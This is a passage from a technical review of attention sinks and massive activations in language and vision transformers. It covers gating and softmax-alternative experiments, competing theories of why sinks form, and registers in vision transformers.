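All five models predict text about equally well. However, changing the learning rate, weight decay and optimizer settings alone produced sink ratios from 18.6% to 56.8% and largest spikes from 1,447 to 12,275. The drop in the largest spike from 3,818 to 1,922 with a fixed gate is therefore hard to interpret, but a sink ratio of 4.5% is far below the range.

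Replacing RMSNorm with DynamicTanh made the spikes much smaller, but the sink ratio rose, which shows that sinks do not require large spikes. Under RMSNorm, a large value in one channel shrinks the others, which turns different spike tokens into nearly the same vector. DynamicTanh prevents this by squashing each channel separately. The model still used the first token as its sink, so it must have made that token's key distinctive in some other way.

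Normalizing each block's output also made the spikes much smaller and left the sinks almost unchanged. But it does not always prevent massive activations. Gemma 3 models also normalize block outputs, and Gemma-3-27B had the largest activation in the survey of 24 open models described earlier. With 4,096 channels and a gain of 1, RMSNorm lets one block add at most 64 to a channel, but many blocks can add to the same channel, and the learned gain can grow. Normalizing outputs probably prevents sudden jumps more reliably than gradual growth, and in several Gemma models the values do grow gradually.

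Models can produce spikes without the quadratic feed-forward block, though the block makes them larger and more abrupt. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues replaced it with a single linear layer, the largest spike was 688 and the sink ratio was 58.9%. In a model with only attention blocks, the largest spike was 637 and the sink ratio was 73.9%. Spikes in both models built up over several layers.

### Fixed and input-dependent gates

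The two gated models in the table provide the most informative comparison. A gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1. If the gate depends on the input, it computes these numbers from the current token's normalized vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$:

$$\mathbf{o}'_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\mathbf{W}_g\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t)\odot\mathbf{o}_t$$

A fixed gate replaces $\mathbf{W}_g\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$ with learned constants. This gives the model no new ability, because multiplying a channel by a constant has the same effect as rescaling the matching row of the output matrix. The fixed gate is therefore a good control for the effect of inserting a gate and training through it. The sink ratio with the fixed gate is 42.2%, so inserting a gate and training through it is not enough to remove sinks.

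The input-dependent gate adds the ability to reduce a head's output for one token and not for the next, and the sinks nearly disappeared once the model had it. This suggests that sinks probably serve to vary how much a head contributes from token to token, since the ordinary weights could already reduce its output by a constant amount.

A gate that received only the token's position left a sink ratio of 41.1%, and one that received only the token's original embedding left 31.1%, so the gate also needs information about the context. A single input-dependent gate shared by all heads left 31.2%, which suggests that heads need separate gates.

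Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 400 billion tokens. They measured the average share of attention on the first token and the average across layers of each layer's largest activation.

| Gate | First-token attention | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
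|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Per channel, input-dependent | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Per head, input-dependent | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Input-dependent, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Fixed | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Per channel, input-dependent, never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last row tests a kind of gate that the 7-billion-parameter experiments did not. This gate depends on the input but can never reduce a channel by more than half. The model kept almost its full sink, so a gate has to be able to close almost completely to be a useful substitute for the sink.

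The gate on the value vectors depends on the token that a head reads from, so it can shrink that token's content for all later tokens but cannot turn the head off for some of them and leave it on for others. The model trained with this gate still gave 29.7% of its attention to the first token, although its largest activations were almost as small as with the best gate.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the gate in their gated model reduced the average magnitude of the attention outputs from 0.71 to 0.05, which is close to the magnitude in the standard model. The sinks in the standard model therefore seem to reduce the heads' output about as much as the gate does, which supports the idea that sinks and gating serve the same function.

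Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the drop in perplexity to the nonlinearity that a gate introduces between the value and output matrices. Nonlinearity cannot explain why the fixed gate lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.917, because multiplying by constants is linear. The fixed gate must have improved training in some other way, so the other gates' gains may not come entirely from removing sinks.

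Gated models also tolerated higher learning rates. Doubling the learning rate raised the perplexity of a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with one. Smaller activations may contribute to this stability but do not fully explain it. When Qiu and colleagues capped the output of every block at 300 or at 100, training without a gate still failed to converge properly at the higher rate.

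The gate improved results on long texts only beyond the length used in training. At 32,000 tokens, the model with a gate scored 79.8 on RULER, a long-context benchmark, and the model without one scored 79.5, so the sink did little or no harm within the trained length. After the researchers stretched the position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens, the model with a gate scored 58.8 at that length and the model without one scored 31.7. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes without further training.

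### Why a learned key also works as a gate

A learned key and value can replace the sink when a fixed gate cannot, even though all of them are constants, because the attention a token gives to the learned key varies. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this for a simpler design, in which each head has only a learned number $b$ that adds $e^b$ to the softmax denominator. The result equals ordinary attention multiplied by the sigmoid gate given earlier for a natural sink, with $b$ in place of the sink's score. The number $b$ is a threshold, and the gate closes when the tokens' combined scores fall below it. With a learned key, $b$ becomes $\mathbf{q}_t\cdot\mathbf{k}'/\sqrt{d}$, so the query can also move the threshold.

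*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) objects that a learned number in the denominator does not depend on the input, which limits how well the model can adjust a head's output to context. This is true of the threshold $b$, but the gate still varies with the scores. It cannot close when the scores are high, though. An explicit gate can, because it depends on the current token's vector and not on how well that token matches the keys.

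This also explains why the results of the two learned-bias experiments agree with those of the gate experiments. In each case, the substitute that worked could vary how much content from other tokens passes through the head.

### Context length and head size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also trained models whose loss covered only later positions in the text, to test whether sinks help with short-range prediction. A head that mainly uses nearby words could ignore most of the distant text by putting its spare attention on the first token.

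| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

They conclude that sinks are mostly a product of training on short contexts. Their measurements do not test that claim well, because they computed every sink ratio on 64-token texts. For the last two models, the training loss applied only after position 1,024. The heads in these models may still use sinks at those later positions, which a 64-token text does not reach. Measuring attention there would show whether they do.

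The result shows that a larger spike does not guarantee more sinks. The second model's largest spike was ten times as large as the baseline's, but its measured sink ratio was lower by more than two thirds. The function of such large spikes in that model is unknown, and they could still support sinks at longer range.

Head size had a strong effect on both measures. As the researchers increased the length of the query and key vectors from 8 to 128, the sink ratio rose from 4.1% to 46.0% and the largest spike from 291 to 3,818. They argue that a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys. But lengthening the vectors also made the attention blocks larger and the models better, lowering perplexity from 11.3 to 10.1.

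A fairer comparison keeps the number of heads times their size constant. With 512 heads of size 8, the sink ratio was 11.0%, against 46.0% with 32 heads of size 128. Head size therefore matters even when total capacity does not change. Small heads can still form sinks, however, since 11.0% of 512 heads is about 56 sink heads per layer, compared with about 15 for 46.0% of 32.

### Alternatives to softmax

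Another approach is to drop the requirement that attention weights sum to one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) tested this in single-head, one-layer models on a task that requires different behavior at a trigger token. With softmax, the head put nearly all its attention on the first position at every token except the trigger. With ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero, the model was about as accurate and gave the first position almost no attention.

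The comparison shows that softmax can cause a sink to form, since nothing else differed between the models. But the researchers designed the task to make a head switch, so the comparison cannot show how often heads in language models face the same problem.

Replacing softmax in full language models has been harder. *Underscoring the Problem* (2026) examines Softpick, a modified softmax that can give tokens exactly zero weight and needs no sink. Softpick comes close to ordinary softmax in small models but falls behind in larger ones. Its developers attribute this to attention heads that die during training. A head that outputs nothing may receive little or no training signal, which would make it hard for the head to recover. A sigmoid gate can become very small but never reaches zero, which may be one reason gates have scaled better.

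### Released models

Developers have started building these substitutes into the models they release. According to Su, Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash both add a learned number per head to the softmax denominator. In MiMo-V2-Flash, some layers can attend to the whole text and others only to a window of recent tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) credits the learned number with greatly improving models with this mix of layers, which then matched or beat models that use full attention in every layer.

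The benefit makes sense for windowed layers because later tokens cannot attend to the usual sink at the start of the text, but the learned number remains available at every position.

Explicit gates are also in use. Qiu and colleagues released their gated models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses gated attention in its global layers, which make up 24 of its 93 layers, and linear attention in the rest. They add that Kimi K3's developers published benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks, so it is not known whether the gates remove sinks over its one-million-token context.

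Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in models with about one million parameters. Results from models this small are weak evidence against those from a 15-billion-parameter model, but they suggest that adding a gate does not always remove sinks.

Explicit gates should make models easier to analyze in one respect, because a gate's value directly shows how far a head is switched off for each token. In a standard model, an analyst has to infer this from the attention weights.

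### When a substitute changes the rest of the model

Retraining shows what can replace a mechanism, but it doesn't rule out that the original model relied on that mechanism. The 7-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh works well with small spikes, while LLaMA2-7B fails if its spikes are set to zero. These results are compatible because LLaMA2-7B's other weights were trained alongside its spikes and depend on them.

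Adding a component can also change how a model organizes its other computations. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* distinguishes do-nothing sinks, whose value vectors are close to zero and let a head do nothing, from broadcast sinks, which add a substantial shared vector to many tokens. In vision transformers, adding gates reduced do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80, so the gated model differed from the original in more than the loss of do-nothing sinks.

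The same could happen in language models, and the sink ratio would not reveal it, because a head that does nothing and a head that broadcasts a vector count equally if their attention patterns match. The few sinks left in a gated language model could have a different function from most sinks in a standard one.

A model can also keep using a sink when a good alternative is available. In another experiment from *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, a small model had to copy one token's content to all the others. The researchers added a separate pathway that could carry this content, but the model still sent it through attention, and one token received up to 91% of the attention. When they penalized the use of attention for shared content, that figure fell to 6% and the error stayed about the same.

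Massive activations survived in GPT-2 with a prepended sink token and with softmax-off-by-one, but a model may not use a workable alternative even when it has one, so these designs might still work under a different training procedure. The comparison between fixed and input-dependent gates is less exposed to this problem because the fixed gate gave the model no usable alternative.

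## Theories of why attention needs a sink

Models mostly stop forming sinks when they are retrained with a gate that can shut off each head's output, which suggests that a sink lets a head reduce its output. Theories differ on why a model needs to do this. In some, an individual head uses a sink when it has nothing useful to add, while in others, sinks keep the tokens' vectors from becoming too similar as they pass through the whole stack of layers.

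### Somewhere harmless to attend

The oldest explanation is the no-op account that Clark and colleagues gave for BERT. Because softmax weights must sum to one, a head with nothing to contribute needs a token that it can attend to without changing its output much. Evan Miller, who proposed softmax-off-by-one, argued that the sum-to-one rule was itself a flaw. A summary on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, describes the flaw as an "off-by-one bug" and the repair as a way for heads to express no preference. In full, Miller's version is

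$$\mathrm{softmax}_1(\mathbf{z})_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{1 + \sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

If three tokens all have a score of −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them a third of the attention. Miller's version gives each about 0.7%, so the head outputs almost nothing.

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, relaxing it should remove them. The survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues reports that Miller's change cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, whose weights need not sum to one, and found no sinks in models with up to one billion parameters.

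OpenAI's gpt-oss models are harder to explain, because the learned number in their softmax denominator already gives each head another way to attend to nothing. Yet Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found massive activations and sinks on the start token, mainly in the middle layers. They suspect that the model still needs the start token as a bias, because the learned number has no value vector. Alternatively, the learned number may be unable to turn off a head when the other tokens' scores are high.

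On this account a sink is a switch, with a constant value vector close to zero and an attention weight that varies. A lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* states how small the value vector has to be. Suppose the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens can then contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$, so

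$$\|\mathbf{v}_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink gets 95% of the attention and the head's output is at most 5% of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value vector can be at most 10.5% of $V_{\max}$. A sink that gets this much attention but has a longer value vector does not reduce the head's output to near zero.

Some sinks may do more than absorb attention. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a head in the language model Phi-3 Medium with two sinks in the same text. The head's outputs formed two clusters, according to which sink each token attended to, and the same clusters appeared in deeper layers. The paper interprets this as tagging, in which each sink marks the tokens that attend to it. If later layers use the tags, these sinks are not no-ops. The clusters show that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. The paper also attributes tagging to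 sinks on later tokens, not to the usual sink on the first token.

### How training could produce the switch

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues built a task small enough to show a sink forming. Each text is a start token followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the probabilities for the next one depend only on the current one and are estimated from Shakespeare. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" or the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger.

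The researchers trained a transformer with one attention head and one feed-forward block. The head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start token everywhere else. Removing the head's output ruined the copying but left the other predictions unaffected, and removing the feed-forward block's output did roughly the reverse. They call this kind of head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

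The model solved the task within about 1,000 steps, but the sink kept getting stronger and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the feed-forward block already predicts the next character correctly. At a character that is not a trigger, the head adds the following amount to the score of each possible next character $k$:

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta_k + n_k\,\xi_k}{e^{\alpha} + n}$$

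Here $\alpha$ is the start token's attention score, with the other scores set to zero, and $\beta_k$ is the start token's value for character $k$. The text so far contains $n$ characters, of which $n_k$ are $k$, and $\xi_k$ is the size of the value vector for $k$. The head does no harm if it adds the same amount for every $k$, so training favors a large $\alpha$, which makes the $n_k\xi_k$ terms negligible.

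The benefit of further increases in $\alpha$ shrinks as $e^{-2\alpha}$, so $\alpha$ grows like $\frac{1}{2}\log t$ with training time $t$, and each tenfold increase in training time multiplies $e^\alpha$ by about 3.2. A large $\alpha$ also pushes the start token's value vector toward a small constant, which in turn makes that token a better place to put attention. The researchers call this mutual reinforcement, and they found similar dynamics during the training of OLMo-7B.

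The same analysis also has solutions without a strong sink. The start token's values can cancel the other terms exactly if $\beta_k = c - e^{-\alpha}n_k\xi_k$ for some constant $c$. But the analysis assumes fixed counts $n_k$, and in real texts the counts vary. No fixed value vector can then cancel the other terms in every text, which is probably why trained models end up with a large $\alpha$ instead.

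In the toy task, models with one or two layers also formed sinks without massive activations. Massive activations appeared only in models with three or more layers that used softmax attention and were trained with the Adam optimizer. Plain gradient descent did not produce them. A head's need to do nothing can therefore explain sinks, but it does not by itself explain massive activations.

### Proofs that some tasks force a sink

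A trained model may form a sink because training happens to favor one or because it can't solve the task without one. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* proves that a softmax model needs a sink to solve the trigger task, which the paper also used to compare softmax with ReLU attention. At a trigger token, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must output zero. As a one-layer softmax model's error goes to zero, its attention to the start token must approach 100% at every non-trigger position.

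The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. The value matrix must then map that token to nearly zero. But at the trigger, the same matrix must pass on the token's content. It cannot do both, because the content is random and varies continuously. The start token is the only one with no content to pass on, so only it can absorb the attention and keep the output at zero.

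The result for deeper models is much weaker, because it guarantees a sink only in at least one layer, at one or more non-trigger positions. The proof also covers only models made entirely of attention layers, so it does not show that a full language model needs sinks. It does extend beyond softmax to any attention whose weights always sum to at least some positive constant, provided that adding a token never raises the weight on another token. Miller's version is not covered because its weights can sum to almost zero.

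Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, object to the proof's assumption that any two tokens that can occur together in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3. They drop this assumption and prove more generally that, under conditions they checked in pretrained models, a head outputs zero for a token if and only if the token attends exclusively to the start token.

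This makes the sink necessary for a zero output, but a head can avoid moving information between tokens without outputting zero. If each token attends only to itself, the head applies the same linear map to each token separately, much like a feed-forward block. Súkeník and colleagues call this diagonal attention and find that it is common in trained transformers. They also prove that, in a wide range of settings, a sink requires smaller weights than diagonal attention. Training usually penalizes large weights, which may be why sinks are more common.

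They also explain why so many heads can use the same sink. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the start token's normalized vector $\mathbf{z}_0$ had a negative cosine with every other token's vector. A head can then score token $i$ for query token $j$ as

$$-(\mathbf{z}_j\cdot\mathbf{z}_0)(\mathbf{z}_0\cdot\mathbf{z}_i)$$

The score is positive for the start token, because the second factor is its squared length, and negative for every other token, because both factors are negative. Any head in these layers can therefore form a sink with one simple pattern in its query and key weights.

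### Keeping tokens distinct through many layers

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) propose instead that sinks limit what they call over-mixing. Attention mixes tokens' vectors, and after many layers the vectors may become too similar to be useful.

In a toy example, three tokens have one channel each, with values 0, 6 and 12. In each layer, every token adds the average of all three to its own value, and the model then rescales the values to keep their average at 6. If a sink with a zero value vector takes 90% of the attention, each token adds only a tenth of the average.

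| Layers | No sink | 90% of attention on the sink |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 6, 12 | 0, 6, 12 |
| 1 | 3, 6, 9 | 0.55, 6, 11.45 |
| 2 | 4.5, 6, 7.5 | 1.04, 6, 10.96 |
| 10 | 5.99, 6, 6.01 | 3.69, 6, 8.31 |

With the sink, it takes about 73 layers for the tokens to become as similar as they are after 10 layers without it.

Barbero and colleagues formalize the idea that sinks reduce mixing between tokens. They bound how much a small change to one token can affect another token's final vector. Information can travel between the two tokens by many routes, moving to a new token or staying in place at each layer. Each route contributes a product of attention weights to the bound. If a sink takes 90% of the attention in every head, each move between ordinary tokens counts for a tenth as much, and a route with three such moves counts for a thousandth as much. The bound treats the attention weights as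 fixed, and because it is only an upper limit, a high value does not mean that the tokens really mix.

They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when the prompt had no start token. But removing the start token probably damages the model in other ways too, which may be why the change spread further. In small models that the researchers had trained with a start token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

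The theory predicts stronger sinks in deeper models, and the Llama 3.1 results fit this prediction. The last column gives the share of heads whose average attention to the start token exceeds 80%, a stricter threshold than the usual 30%.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Share with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

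The larger models also have more heads per layer, so depth may not be the cause. With more heads, each one could be more specialized and so more often have no relevant input to act on, which would favor the no-op account.

It also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and much more common after training on longer ones. (Sun, Canziani and colleagues reported an apparent link to short contexts, but it rests on 64-token measurements.) This result does not distinguish between the theories either, because a longer text also contains more irrelevant tokens for an idle head to avoid.

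Results from another set of these small models, in which each token could attend only to its own document, are harder to reconcile with over-mixing. The sink ratio was 28%, 83% or 91%, depending on how the researchers used the start token, but the loss was 2.67 every time, so at this size a model with far fewer sinks predicted text equally well.

Mixing can also make tokens less similar. In the three-token example, suppose the value matrix multiplies the average by −0.5. The tokens become −3, 3 and 9. The differences between them are unchanged, but the part they share has halved, so they are more distinct. Súkeník and colleagues derived general conditions for this and checked them in four language models. In most heads, more even attention made tokens more similar, so the premise of the over-mixing theory usually holds in trained models, although those models learned their value matrices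 alongside their sinks.

Over-mixing also occurs in graph transformers, which process networks such as molecules, and it gets worse as the models get deeper. Yet *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) reports that one design, GRIT, rarely forms sinks on molecules, and forms even fewer when trained on larger graphs. Replacing its attention with the dot-product kind used in language models made sinks far more common. The risk of over-mixing therefore produces sinks only if the attention mechanism also makes them easy to form.

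In the over-mixing theory, sinks control how information flows through the layers of the network. A head doesn't have to switch between open and closed to limit mixing, since it can stay nearly closed all the time. But the comparison of fixed and input-dependent gates indicated that a model can keep a head nearly closed without a sink. Over-mixing may explain why models benefit from nearly closed heads, but not why those heads have to open again for some tokens.

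Some heads clearly do shift attention away from the sink for certain inputs. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B's first layer that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In their example, the start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest. They compare the head to an if-else statement, which fits the no-op account's description of a head as a switch.

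### One long vector compresses the whole representation

Earlier work had found that in the middle layers of language models, the tokens' vectors together vary along surprisingly few directions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues show that a massive activation is enough to cause this, because it makes a single token's vector very long.

Write the vectors of $T$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$. Let the first row have length $M$ and the other rows length $m$, so that the total squared size is $M^2 + (T-1)m^2$. For any direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1, the part of this total that lies along $\mathbf{u}$ is $\|\mathbf{X}\mathbf{u}\|^2$. The top singular direction is the one with the largest part. Choosing $\mathbf{u}$ along the first row already gives at least $M^2$, since the other rows can only add to it. The top direction's share $p$ is therefore at least

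$$p \ge \frac{M^2}{M^2 + (T-1)\,m^2}$$

The two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, give $M^2 \approx 9.27$ million. If the other tokens have a typical channel value of 0.4, then $m^2 \approx 655$ over 4,096 channels. With $T = 1{,}024$, the other tokens add up to about 0.67 million, so the top direction accounts for at least 93% of the total.

The paper measures compression by entropy, which is low when a few directions dominate. If the top direction has a 93% share, the entropy is at most about 1.03 bits, while 1,024 equally strong directions would give 10 bits.

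LLaMA2-7B often has a second spike token, but it barely changes the result because it adds to the same direction. Text length matters more, and with 16,384 tokens and the same vector norms, the guaranteed share falls to 46%.

The bound holds even if the 1,023 ordinary vectors all point in different directions, because one long row is enough to dominate the matrix. Low entropy is therefore not evidence that ordinary tokens have lost information. Recomputing the entropy without the first row would show whether they are compressed too.

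To test the theory, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the feed-forward block adds to the start token in the layers where massive activations form. In LLaMA3-8B, they did this only in the first layer. The start token's norm then stayed at most twice that of other tokens, and the normalized entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The sink ratio in later layers fell from 85–100% to zero. Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M build up their massive activations in several layers, and removing only some of these contributions had a partial effect.

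The ablation supports the claim about compression, which also follows from the algebra. The link to sinks is less certain. The researchers removed the block's whole output for that token, not just the spike, and they report exceptions in which sinks remained without the compression. Layer-to-layer changes in the start token's norm had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, but only 0.58 with changes in the sink ratio. Models retrained with DynamicTanh also form sinks without large spikes.

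### Three phases of depth

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use these results to develop a theory of how language models divide work between layers. In roughly the first 20% of layers, attention spreads widely and tokens exchange information. Massive activations then appear, and sinks limit further mixing until about 85% of the depth. In the last layers, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until their norms are closer to the start token's, and many heads attend to the current or previous token.

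The paper connects these phases to performance on different tasks. Simple classifiers trained on a layer's vectors were most accurate at 25% to 75% of the depth. Next-word prediction kept improving to the last layer, with some of the largest gains in the last phase. These results fit the three phases but do not show that massive activations cause the pattern. Each classifier uses a token's vector, and the compression bound does not constrain the vectors of ordinary tokens.

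In this theory, the massive activation is a constant that marks out a phase of the network. The sinks it supports still respond to the input, because their strength in the middle and late layers differed between prompts. Finding the same phases in models without massive activations would count against the theory, and gated models would be a good place to test this. Some hybrid models already fit the theory awkwardly, since they create a massive activation just before each full-attention layer and remove most of it afterward.

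### Separate roles for the sink and the spike

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that sinks help prevent over-mixing by limiting mixing among ordinary tokens, and massive activations by limiting mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink.

The three-token example shows why both might be necessary. If the sink's value were 20 instead of zero, 90% attention to it would add 18 to every token. After rescaling, the tokens would be about 4.5, 6 and 7.5, which is more similar than after one layer with no sink. A sink therefore prevents over-mixing only if its value vector is small. A massive activation can help keep that vector small, because the value matrix then has only one nearly constant vector to map to almost zero.

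The paper's intervention fits this explanation. Removing the sink token's value vector brought the sinks back after the massive activations had been completely suppressed. A sink may therefore need a harmless value vector rather than a massive activation.

The paper also argues that learned key and value biases, gates and normalization layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. The retraining experiments agree with this for normalization but only partly for gates, because the most effective gates also removed the sinks.

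Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look to training for the connection between attention sinks and massive activations. When many later tokens attend to one token, gradients from all of them flow back to it. They show that sinks can concentrate gradients on the sink token this way, and they propose that massive activations are a response. A massive activation could plausibly help because RMSNorm divides the gradient passing through it by the size of the vector, so a larger vector receives a smaller gradient.

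This reverses the usual order, in which the spike creates the sink, but both can be true, because removing the spike from a finished model can remove the sink even if the sink came first during training. The toy task of Guo and colleagues offers some support, since sinks formed in it without spikes, and spikes depended on the optimizer. In Pythia, however, sinks and massive activations both appeared at around step 1,000. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined no saved versions of the model between steps 1 and 1,000, so their measurements cannot show which came first.

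## High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A high-norm token in a vision transformer can contain information that the rest of the model doesn't need, so two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Researchers who trained probes on these tokens could tell what the whole image shows, which suggests that the model stores information there. But the model's accuracy barely changed when researchers replaced such tokens with constants, which suggests that the tokens are only biases.

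### What high-norm tokens contain

Darcet and colleagues worked mainly with the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers. The norms of a few patches begin to exceed the rest around layer 15, and at the output they are roughly ten times as large. Because these patches look much like their neighbors, the model can overwrite them without losing much information. Position in the image also affects where high-norm tokens form. In the released model, they were more common in certain vertical stripes, which the researchers traced to the way training resized the position embeddings.

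"Vision Transformers Need Registers" trained linear probes on the output vectors to test what high-norm tokens contain. One probe predicted a patch's position in the image, and another reconstructed the patch's pixels.

| Probe | Ordinary patches | High-norm patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position predicted correctly | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixel reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |

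The high-norm tokens do worse on all three measures. This is weaker evidence of lost information than it looks, because the researchers seem to have trained one probe per task on all patches together. About 98% of those patches are ordinary, so the probe may fit the high-norm ones badly.

They also tested whether individual tokens hold information about the whole image. From each image they picked one token at random, either high-norm or ordinary, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. For comparison, they did the same with the class token, an extra token that the model uses to represent the whole image.

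| Dataset | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| DTD (textures) | 63.1% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| CUB (bird species) | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |
| Aircraft (aircraft models) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Cars (car models) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

On datasets whose classes differ in small details, high-norm tokens are much more accurate than ordinary patch tokens. A patch of empty sky doesn't show an aircraft's model, so a high-norm token on that patch must have received the information from other patches through attention. On ImageNet the advantage is only 3.2 points, and the high-norm token is far less accurate than the class token.

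Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, well-trained models learn to recognize redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve global information. The probes support the claim about storage but don't test whether the model retrieves what it has stored.

### Trained registers

If the model overwrites patches because it needs spare tokens, supplying spare tokens should protect the patches. Darcet and colleagues therefore trained new models with spare tokens called registers. Each register starts from a learned vector that is the same for every image, takes part in every layer like any other token, and is discarded at the output. One register removed the visible artifacts from attention maps. The team settled on four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

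The table compares models trained with and without registers. Object discovery uses LOST, an algorithm that locates objects without labels by comparing patches with one another.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUd) | Object discovery (VOC 2007) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 to 84.7 | 38.9 to 39.1 | 0.511 to 0.512 | 11.7 to 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 to 78.1 | 26.6 to 26.7 | 0.702 to 0.661 | 38.8 to 37.1 |
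| DINOv2 | 84.3 to 84.8 | 46.6 to 47.9 | 0.378 to 0.366 | 35.3 to 55.4 |

Registers hardly affect classification, but they greatly improve object discovery in two of the models. For OpenCLIP, LOST was run on the value vectors, which don't show the artifacts visible in the model's keys and queries. OpenCLIP's value matrix apparently maps the extreme part of a high-norm token to almost zero, as happens with many sinks in language models.

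The registers take over the role of the high-norm patches. On the Aircraft dataset, a classifier reached 73.3% accuracy using a high-norm patch from a DINOv2 model without registers, and 71.1% using the register from a model with one register. Accuracy from ordinary patches stayed at about 15% in both models. Ordinary patches also kept about the same amount of local information, with position accuracies of 66.3% without registers and 65.8% with four.

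### Which models have high-norm tokens

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated these experiments on more models. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in much smaller models of other families, including DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. OpenCLIP-B had higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP-H. Size therefore doesn't determine whether high-norm tokens form. The training method probably matters too, since the original DINO has none.

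The study also reports that attention artifacts can occur without high output norms. In DINOv2-L, some patches receive a great deal of the class token's attention in the last layer, yet their norms at the output are not unusual. This is probably because the attention and the norms are measured at different depths. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that high norms appear in this model at layer 17 and drop in the output of the last layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise found massive activations in its later layers but not in its final output. Attention in the last layer is computed from the vectors before the drop, so the patches that attract it can still have high norms at that point, which would be missed by measuring only the output.

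Baxevanakis and colleagues then repeated the probes. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, so every model has outliers, even DINOv2-S, which has no separate group of high-norm tokens and serves as a control. Swin-S and PVT-b2 are hierarchical models, which work at several image resolutions and have no class token, so for them the last column gives the accuracy from the average output token.

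| Model | Position, ordinary | Position, outlier | Class, ordinary | Class, outlier | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% |
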